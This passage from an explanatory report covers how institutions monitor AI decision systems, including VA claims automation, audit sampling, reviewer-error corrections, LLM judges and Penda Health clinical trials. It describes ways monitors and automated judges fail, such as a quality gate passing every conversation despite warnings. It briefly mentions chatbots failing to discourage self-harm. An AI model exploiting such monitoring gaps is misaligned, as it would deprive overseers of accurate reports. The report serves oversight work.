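Recording clinicians' first judgements helps a hospital tell whether they are overriding a model less because it has improved or because they are deferring to it more. In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, or 38%, but they rejected its suggestion in only 8%. If first-judgement disagreement stayed at 38% while overrides fell, a hospital would have good reason to suspect growing deference. If both fell, the model might have improved, or the cases might have become easier. A hospital couldn't distinguish these possibilities from override records alone.

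This takes extra work, and officers could rush a first judgement that they expect to revise. The bank could ask for a first judgement on only some files, but it should choose those files itself, because officers might otherwise skip the difficult ones.

Reason codes can use the same categories as appeal reversals, such as wrong data or model error, plus one for exceptions that bank policy allows. Officers in a hurry may pick whichever code comes first, so an engineer still needs to read some of the files before drawing conclusions. Any estimate of the model's error rate also has to allow for reviewers' mistakes.

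The bank can record whether an applicant repaid only if the officer approved the loan, a problem known as selective labels. Officers also choose the applicants they trust, so these outcomes are a poor guide to whether the other applicants the model refused would have repaid.

### Automated claims processing at Veterans Affairs

The VA is a current example of how hard it is to interpret operators' complaints without such records. In November 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that employees said an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can cause errors, or delay or deny benefits. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that a member of Congress had described similar accounts from VA employees in July.

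The description fits Automated Decision Support, one of VA's main claims tools, though it might also fit other automated systems that VA runs. Automated Decision Support uses machine learning to retrieve information for a claim, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The tool searches a veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor, who decides the disability rating, according to the military news outlet The War Horse. If the summary omits a diagnosis, the processor has to open the file to find it.

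An earlier phase of VA's claims automation had a similar problem. VA's inspector general reviewed that phase in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). Fox News reported at the time that more than a quarter of the 60 high-blood-pressure claims in the review had ended in wrong decisions.

VA's published figures show that about 83% of claims are free of errors, up from a low of around 79% in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). VA officials prefer to cite 94%, the accuracy for each issue within a claim, such as a knee injury or hearing loss. The two figures are compatible. If a claim has three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of a correct decision, the chance that the whole claim is right is 0.94³, or 83%.

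An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that its auditors find a higher error rate than VA does, because VA's internal reviewers use a limited checklist. The number of veterans waiting for a second review of their claim has doubled since January 2025. VA denied 39% of claims in the last three months of 2025, up from 35% in the 2024 fiscal year, though the additional denials may have been correct.

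VA defends the tool by saying that people make the decisions. Officials told Congress in April that the tool never denies a claim, that processors can look for anything missing from it, and that accuracy was at its highest in two years. Another official told a House hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as FedScoop reported.

That assurance doesn't cover every automated benefit decision. VA uses a separate system, based on predefined rules rather than machine learning, for some claims about service-connected deaths. The system processed some of these claims from beginning to end, so no operator could catch a mistake. In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), VA OIG found that at least 2% of the system's decisions had legal errors and that VA's quality review was less rigorous than for traditional claims.

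The claims processors may be right about their tool, but we can't confirm it from the overall figures, which don't separate claims with a faulty summary from other claims. Workload is another plausible explanation. VA has lost 2,400 claims processors under the current administration and reinstated mandatory overtime, and employees told NOTUS that pressure to meet production targets was causing mistakes. A lawyer who represents veterans said that some staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." The tool and the workload can also both contribute to the same mistake, since a processor with more time might have caught the faulty summary.

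### Is human oversight a false reassurance?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that they often can't. Green argues that requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because officials can point to the person who makes the final decision instead of showing that the system works. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

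The trials support the first part of his argument, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received contained errors. The second part is a claim about politics and institutions, which experiments on individual operators can't test. But VA relies heavily on the fact that an employee decides each claim when it answers its critics, and that fact alone doesn't show how many faulty summaries employees catch.

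Imperfect oversight can be much better than none. Workers in Allegheny County stopped 43% of the investigations into calls mistakenly labelled mandatory. If the county had automatically investigated every call labelled mandatory, it would have investigated all of these, and the database queries would still have needed repair. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should give people the autonomy to contradict a model and better ways to identify its mistakes.

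Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that any human oversight will work, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. VA could produce some of that evidence by giving claims processors old files with summaries that omit a known piece of evidence. The processors would work under their normal time limits, and VA would publish the share of omissions they catch.

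## Which decisions should be reviewed, and how many?

An operator who overrides a model corrects one case. A bank that uses a known rule to select decisions for review can also measure how often its decisions are wrong, including those nobody complained about. Reviewers check each decision in this audit sample against the evidence, for instance by comparing the income on record with the payslip. This can reveal wrong facts and misapplied rules, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

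### Random, risky or disputed cases

Random selection is the simplest way to measure errors because every decision has the same chance of review, but it finds them slowly. If 2% of decisions are wrong, reviewers read about 50 files for each error. Risk-based selection finds more errors per hour by concentrating on suspicious cases, such as applicants whose recorded income has halved since last year. Complaint-driven selection can lead reviewers to errors that no risk rule would pick out, because applicants know things the bank doesn't.

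A bank that reviews only risky or disputed decisions can't estimate the error rate for all its decisions. If it uses a risk rule to choose cases, the other decisions have no chance of review. If it relies on complaints, the chance of review depends on how likely each affected person is to complain, which the bank doesn't know. In either case, the bank can estimate the overall rate by also reviewing a random sample of the remaining decisions.

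Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions, and a risk rule flags 500 of them. Reviewers check a random half of the flagged decisions and a random 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reviews | 250 | 190 |
| Errors found | 50 | 2 |
| Decisions that each review represents | 2 | 50 |
| Estimated errors | 100 | 100 |

The estimated total is 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2%. Using only the flagged cases would give an estimate of 20%, and treating all 440 reviews as one sample would give 12%. The weights of 2 and 50 correct for the unequal chances of review. Each weight is 1 divided by a decision's chance of being reviewed, a method called Horvitz-Thompson weighting. The chances can differ by any amount, as long as the bank knows them and none is zero.

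Half of the estimated errors are extrapolated from two that reviewers found among 190 unflagged decisions. Finding one more error in that sample would have raised the estimated overall error rate to 2.5%. An exact 95% interval for 2 errors in 190 cases is 0.13% to 3.75%, or 12 to 356 wrong decisions among the 9,500 unflagged ones. The overall error rate could therefore be between about 1.1% and 4.6%, even if the estimate for the flagged cases were perfect.

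Reviewing 440 decisions chosen entirely at random would have measured the overall error rate slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 0.65 percentage points instead of 0.70, but reviewers would have found only about 9 errors instead of 52. The most precise estimate would come from reviewing about 75 flagged cases and 365 unflagged ones. A bank that also wants to correct errors has good reason to review more flagged cases than that.

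More complex designs make some cases more likely to be reviewed than others. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) request human labels more often where machine predictions are more uncertain, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

### How many reviews are enough?

If reviewers find no errors in 300 random cases, the error rate is probably below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the bank can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives approximately this upper limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 error-free cases.

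Detecting a change takes more reviews than many people expect. Suppose the error rate is normally 2%, and the bank wants an 80% chance of noticing if it doubles to 4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula gives:

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection, or power. The bank would raise an alarm if reviewers found 13 or more errors in the 390 cases. It would expect about 8 errors at the normal rate and 16 at double that rate.

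This calculation treats the 2% as known. If it is an estimate from last year's sample, the bank needs about 900 reviews in each year to detect the same change. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many decisions the bank makes, so auditing a million decisions takes little more work than auditing 10,000. If the bank repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, and it can use sequential tests to control this.

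#### Tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with tests, and should state in advance how likely each test is to raise a false alarm or miss a problem. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found plans for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Their paper covers predictive models but not generative ones.

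They propose two tests of a model's performance. One checks whether performance has fallen since deployment by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses based on what would matter clinically:

- Starting assumption: performance before − performance now ≤ τ
- Alarm: the data show that the fall is greater than τ

The other test checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum, regardless of how good the model was before. A model that launched far above the minimum could fail the test for a decline and still pass this one.

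Setting the tolerance in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. It also addresses a weakness of the drift monitors described earlier, which can raise alarms about harmless shifts. But Dolin and colleagues present the tests as ways to demonstrate sustained performance and verify compliance, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of either. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the model performs acceptably, so a hospital that reviews few cases will usually fail to detect a model that doesn't.

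For example, suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 2% and the true rate is 4%. With 50 reviews and a false-alarm limit of 5%, it takes four errors to trigger the alarm, which would happen only 14% of the time. To show that the rate is below 4%, the hospital should assume that it is 4% or higher and look for evidence against that. A run of 74 random cases without an error would be enough.

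### Why small groups need their own samples

Dolin and colleagues also warn that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 applicants speak little English, and the error rate for this group rises from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.36%. To detect that increase with the same power as before, the bank would have to review practically all 10,000 decisions. If it sampled the group separately, 15 reviews would be enough, with an alarm at two errors.

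A general sample also provides almost no reassurance about a small group. A random sample of 300 decisions would include about six from these applicants. If all six were correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 39%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the bank would need to review about 59 decisions from the group and find no errors. It can include these reviews in its overall estimate if it gives them less weight, because each represents only three or four applicants.

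This works only for groups that the bank thought to sample. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching the data for the group with the largest decline, subject to a minimum size, but list this as an open problem. As with clusters of complaints, the bank should use new cases to confirm any group it finds this way.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors and find fault with some correct decisions. If the bank knows how often they do each, it can correct the error rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

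true rate = (observed rate − false-fault rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-fault rate)

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors, wrongly fault 2% of correct decisions, and report that 5% of decisions are wrong. The corrected error rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02), or about 4.4%. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 44 are wrong, and reviewers catch 31 of them. They also fault 19 of the 956 correct decisions, which brings the number of reported errors to 50, or 5%.

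The two kinds of mistake largely cancel out here, as they did in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier caught 82.5% of vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Correcting for these mistakes only moved the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%. But a total can be nearly right even when many individual findings are wrong. In the bank example, 19 of the 50 decisions that reviewers faulted were correct.

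When errors are rare, the correction depends almost entirely on the false-fault rate. If the same reviewers reported that 2% of decisions were wrong, the corrected rate would be zero, because their mistakes alone could account for every finding. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) counted mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, where there was only about one true case per thousand reports. False flags could easily have outnumbered true ones, so the study applied the correction only within a group of reports where true cases were far more common.

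The bank can measure reviewers' mistakes by mixing in cases with known answers, but it needs many of them. If reviewers wrongly fault 2 out of 100 decisions known to be correct, the true rate at which they fault correct decisions could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. In the example, the corrected error rate is 6.9% if that rate is 0.2%, and zero if it is 5% or more. The known cases also need to resemble real ones, because reviewers may catch an obvious planted error but miss a subtle real one.

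#### Double review

In blind double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. Hiding the model's output as well, where the task allows it, reduces automation bias. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people look for defects in 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common.

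They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, but two people who each flag few conversations will often agree by chance. At their rates of flagging, chance agreement would be about 74%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

κ = (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.61

Two reviewers can be in what is conventionally called substantial agreement and still leave the defect rate uncertain. If both flag 10% of decisions and only one flags another 10%, the defect rate is 10% when a defect requires both flags and 20% when one flag is enough. A deployer that changed this rule between two audits could appear to double or halve its defect rate. It should keep the rule the same and publish how often the reviewers disagree along with the defect rate.

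A third person can examine the disputed cases. In this study, seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had missed, so counting only agreed defects would have left out almost half of them. Both counts omit defects that neither reviewer flagged, but the overlap between the reviewers' flags gives a rough estimate of how many there were. If every flag was right and the reviewers' misses were unrelated, there were about 17 defects in total (15 × 9 ÷ 8), one more than the 16 flagged. But reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the real number is probably higher.

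### Deciding when to pay for labels

A team with a limited budget must also choose when to ask experts for labels. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), an early study of this choice, compares three policies. Periodic querying requests a batch of labels at fixed intervals. Request-and-reverify requests them only when a monitor detects a change in the inputs. The paper's own method, also called MLDemon, starts with a fixed schedule and uses past batches to check whether the monitor's signal has predicted changes in accuracy. It waits longer before requesting the next batch if the signal has been predictive and the monitor now detects no change, and it keeps to the schedule if the signal has not been predictive.

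A team that collects labels only after an alarm detects a change in the inputs can miss concept drift, which can leave the inputs unchanged. The team then collects no new labels, and its dashboard keeps showing the last accuracy estimate while the model gets worse. Ginart and colleagues prove that this labeling policy has no useful worst-case guarantee, however slowly the data drift.

MLDemon outperformed the other approaches in experiments on data that changed over time. But in the worst case it is no better than a fixed schedule, apart from minor factors, and the MLDemon paper proves that no other policy can be either. A team without the resources to build such a system therefore loses little worst-case protection by reviewing a batch of cases every month instead.

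The theory also shows that when a model keeps changing, halving the permitted error in the accuracy estimate takes about eight times as many labels over the same period. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many labels, and the team must collect them in half the time because labels go out of date sooner under the stricter standard.

These guarantees assume that the data change gradually. If a payroll supplier suddenly switched to fortnightly pay, the bank could repeat the same error until the next batch of reviews. Reviewing more often, or adding a batch after every known change to the software or data, would limit the damage.

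### Combining human and machine reviews

Software can review every decision cheaply, but its judgements may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human reviews to correct a large number of machine ones. The basic estimate is:

error rate = machine's rate on the large set + (human rate − machine's rate) on the small set

Suppose a bank has 10,000 decisions, and people review a random 400 of them. A machine reviewer checks all 10,000. Among the 400, people find 16 errors (4%) and the machine reports 22 (5.5%), so the machine's rate is 1.5 points too high. The machine reports errors in 6% of the other 9,600 decisions. Subtracting the 1.5 points gives an estimated error rate of 4.5%.

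This estimate is unbiased even if the machine is a poor reviewer, but it can then be less precise than an estimate from human reviews alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the machine less weight when it agrees less with people. If the machine caught 13 of the 16 errors that people found, its weight would be about 0.56 and the estimate would be 4.3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 5.7%. The 400 human reviews alone would give an interval of 2.1% to 5.9%. Adding the machine's reviews therefore improves precision about as much as adding 300 human reviews would.

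*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study: the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly *R*², the squared correlation between human and machine judgements, so an *R*² of 0.5 halves it. The paper's formulas also show that the savings can be small when errors are rare. A machine that catches 90% of errors and wrongly faults 5% of correct decisions saves about 67% of the human reviews if 20% of decisions are wrong. If 2% are wrong, it saves only about 23%, because most of the decisions it faults are correct.

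Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the machine reviewer is no more accurate than the model under review, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when state-of-the-art models evaluated much weaker ones. A bank could see such savings, since a strong language model that reads the payslips may be better at spotting a wrong income than a small credit model that isn't given them.

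Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction can use the same human reviews. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered estimates are more precise than Rogan-Gladen estimates in large samples. In the paper's simulations, they also had less bias and narrower intervals. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of how often the machine misses errors and how often it wrongly faults correct decisions.

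The human reviews still have to be a random sample. If the bank used complaints instead, it would measure the machine reviewer's errors on disputed cases and wrongly use them to correct its results on all the others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows with housing data that every method tested was biased when the chance of having a label depended on the missing value itself. It also shows that confidence intervals were too narrow when the same labels were used both to train the predictor and to correct it. A bank that uses its human reviews to improve a machine reviewer therefore needs new human reviews to measure the machine's performance.

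### Language models as first reviewers

The machine reviewer is now often a language model, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. It can read a whole file or conversation and explain what looks wrong. Developers often check such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. When errors are rare, agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because a judge that approves everything still agrees with people in most cases.

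Scoring more cases doesn't remove a judge's bias, and it makes the result look more certain. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine-translation systems using scores from a language model. The 95% intervals based on those scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human ratings brought that rate close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. With few human ratings, however, the standard prediction-powered test, which combines the two sources, could raise too many false alarms.

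Some biases are unrelated to answer quality. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever of two answers came second. A team can detect this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The judge in *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, was too strict and reported too many violations. The study publishes the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected one to show how much the judge's mistakes could matter, which is sensible when the correction rests on a small audit.

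#### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

Zhang and colleagues studied what a language-model judge missed in the coffee-ordering agent. In one set of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, found no failures, but a human analyst found 23 distinct defects. The Rogan-Gladen formula would not have helped, because it always corrects an observed rate of zero to zero or less.

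The judge was only part of the problem. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with the contents of an order or its confirmation. But the scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge marked down 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed.

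The judge's notes listed suspected defects, and software sorted them by keyword, so they don't show how many real defects the judge caught. The test conversations also included an unusually large share of difficult situations. But the case shows that a team can get a failure rate of zero from a system that constantly produces warnings. Before trusting such a rate, the team should insert a few known defects and check that the gate fails them.

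A bank can use a language model more safely by using it the way the earlier example uses the risk rule. The model sorts all 10,000 decisions into those it flags as wrong and those it passes, and people review a random sample of each. The sample of passed decisions reveals errors that the model missed, and the bank can weight the results as before.

#### New versions need new checks

A judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as the share of wrong answers it catches minus the share of right answers it faults, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that using the same correction for the judge's errors on both models could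 make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking.

This could easily happen when a bank updates its own model. Suppose a judge catches 70% of the old version's errors but only 40% of the new version's, because the new errors are subtler. It wrongly faults 2% of correct decisions from either version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
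| True error rate | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| Rate that the judge reports | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Rate after the old version's correction | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The new version makes about 60% more errors but looks better in the corrected figures. To avoid this mistake, the bank needs a new random sample of human reviews whenever the model or the judge changes.

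## How are failures and their effects on people tracked over time?

Failure monitoring counts a model's errors, while impact monitoring measures how those errors affect people. A benefits agency can use a random audit to estimate how often its decisions are wrong, but the audit won't show what happens to people as a result. Suppose a model wrongly stops 100 of 10,000 housing benefit claims, and each of those households then can't pay its rent. The error rate is only 1%, but these errors do far more harm than 500 that each delay a payment by a day.

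An accurate model can also leave people worse off. Suppose a model correctly predicts which claimants will miss a document deadline. The agency could send those people reminders, which would help more of them keep their benefits, or close their cases early to save work, which would make eligible people lose money. If it closed the cases, the model would still look highly accurate, partly because people whose cases are closed can't meet the deadline.

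### What to record about each failure

For the misread payslips in the earlier loan example, a usable record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Loan refused | Identifies what to reconsider |
| Model version | 3.2 | Shows whether an update caused the fault |
| Input | Monthly income of 1,477 (correct figure: 3,200) | Lets an engineer reproduce the error |
| Error type | Wrong data: fortnightly pay read as monthly | Groups similar failures |
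| Severity | High | Sets the order of repairs |
| People affected | 800 wrongly refused | Measures the scale |
| How found | Complaint from an applicant | Shows which signals work |
| Start date | 3 March | Gives the time to detection |
| Detection date | 12 June | Gives the time to detection |

The fault went undetected for 101 days. The bank can find the fault's start date only by reviewing old applications, because the first complaint may have arrived weeks after the first wrong refusal. If staff enter the date of the first complaint as the start date, the bank will appear to detect almost every fault immediately.

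The record also keeps the number of faults separate from the number of people affected. Here there was one fault, 800 wrong refusals and perhaps a dozen complaints. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, similarly groups media reports about the same event. Counting reports instead of events would mostly measure press interest. In March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

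*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable. Staff should therefore be able to enter "unknown" in those fields and correct the record later, instead of guessing.

Near misses belong in the same log. If loan officers correct nine out of ten misread incomes before a refusal goes out, a log of wrong refusals will include only a tenth of the payroll feed's errors. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, any employee can report a safety concern, including a serious error that harmed nobody (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). As with overrides, though, a fall in near misses may only mean that operators are catching fewer errors.

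### Why counts need a denominator

Suppose a bank finds 40 wrong refusals among 20,000 applications one year and 60 among 60,000 the next. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per 1,000 applications. Both numbers matter because each applicant is now less likely to be wrongly refused, but the model has harmed more people.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a raw count mixes together how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. It recommends defining the question first by stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For the payroll fault, the question could be what share of loan applicants with fortnightly pay the bank wrongly refuses each month. Dividing these refusals by all loan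 applicants would make the same fault look much smaller.

Trends in the number of recorded errors can be more reliable than the number itself. If the bank finds one in ten of its wrong refusals every year, its count is far too low, but the percentage change from year to year is still right. The trend becomes misleading if the bank gets better at finding errors or if publicity prompts more people to complain.

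An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable counts can be. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The search returned two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries described individuals. The other six were safety tests and composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. These six must account for nearly all of the estimated total, so the increase doesn't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

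*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a failure budget, which limits the number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. A system that helps decide credit applications may have at most 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests, while a customer-service chatbot may have 5. In the paper's example, a credit system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, or 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000. That is 5% of its budget, although the paper gives 50% and issues a warning.

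More seriously, the budget counts only failures that somebody has observed, so a bank that hasn't noticed its payroll fault would have a perfect score.

### How long public failures went unnoticed

Bajaj assembled a dataset of 50 AI incidents. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns at companies, and 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports. In 19 of the 36 public cases (53%), the failure was silent, and people discovered it only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

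| Type of failure | Public cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Evaluation, meaning faults in the tests or monitors | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| All public cases | 36 | 19 | 3 days |

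In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 had started following instructions differently, a case of drift. According to Bajaj, the evidence came from developer forum posts about a week after the change, and no monitor had raised an alarm.

The 53% share of failures classed as silent depends heavily on definitions. Bajaj treats evaluation failures as silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. Silent failures are also supposed to take weeks or months to discover, but at least two of the eight in the safety group must have surfaced within three days, given the group's low median discovery time. A second person labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure every time, but didn't check whether each failure was silent. The cases also include software that isn't machine learning, such as the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system,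 whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices.

Drawing cases from public sources could make the share of silent failures look higher or lower than it is. Suppose companies have 100 failures, of which monitors quickly catch 80 and miss 20. If 5% of the quickly caught failures become public, but 25% of the silent ones do because they have time to cause serious harm, the public record will contain four caught failures and five silent ones. Silent failures would then make up 56% of the public record but only 20% of all failures. But failures that nobody has discovered can't appear in any public source, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are.

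Bajaj argues that source bias doesn't explain the result, because all the infrastructure failures triggered alerts or were discovered fairly soon, as expected. But that doesn't show how many failures of each type became public. With the 14 composites included, the share of silent failures is almost the same, at 52%, but this doesn't confirm the result either, because Bajaj chose what went into them.

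Times to detection have a similar problem. Suppose half of all failures take a month to discover and the other half take two years. A dataset of failures that began in the past year will contain only those found within a month, so the typical time to detection will appear to be a month. As with loans, a deployer can reduce this error in its own records by comparing failures at the same age.

### Measuring what happens to people

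To learn whether its decisions caused people to lose their homes, the benefits agency could phone a random sample of claimants three months after the decision and ask whether they had paid their rent. It would also need a comparison group whose claims staff had handled without the model, because rents might have risen for everyone.

#### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Korom and colleagues did something similar with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. During a visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician with a suggested correction, which they can ignore.

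From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared almost 40,000 visits. The tool ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

This comparison soon showed that the alerts were making little difference. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal still unresolved. Penda watched clinicians at work and found that the software was often too slow to be useful. After Penda sped it up and started coaching staff, that share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

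Using patient records, 108 physicians rated errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

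Those are large improvements, but the raters judged only what clinicians wrote down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

#### What the follow-up calls couldn't establish

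Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

About 61% of patients in each group didn't respond. In the group with the tool, the share who weren't feeling better could be anywhere from 1.5% to 63%, depending on how the missing patients were doing. The equal response rates are some reassurance, but different kinds of patient may still have responded in each group. The study therefore couldn't establish whether fewer errors had made patients healthier. Korom and colleagues treat the outcome results as exploratory and say the study was short and too small to detect a difference of this size.

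Some outcome measures can reward bad care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate ones (12.3%). A clinic that judged its staff by how often patients sought care elsewhere might encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the group without it. Both groups had roughly three reports per 10,000 visits, too few for a useful comparison. In three of the five cases without the tool, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, red alerts that were hidden from the clinician might have helped. In the group with the tool, an infant died after several red alerts about breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts didn't always appear on screen. Reviewers found no case in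 which the tool's advice had caused harm.

#### A trial with better follow-up

A 2026 randomised trial of nearly the same tool solved most of the missing-data problem. The trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled almost 9,700 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Research staff who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, kept trying those they couldn't reach, and lost contact with fewer than 1%.

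The researchers had chosen treatment failure as the main outcome in advance. It meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The adjustment mattered because patients were unevenly spread. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it.

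The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool kept better records and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Better decisions may improve health only slightly within two weeks, since many patients recover anyway and others don't follow their treatment. The tool could still help a few people a great deal. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her identify a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are too rare to change the overall failure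 rate much, and a single success doesn't show how often the tool helps.

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed by patients' age or the other characteristics they examined. But the trial had only 196 treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a difference between groups.

### Effects that no single report shows

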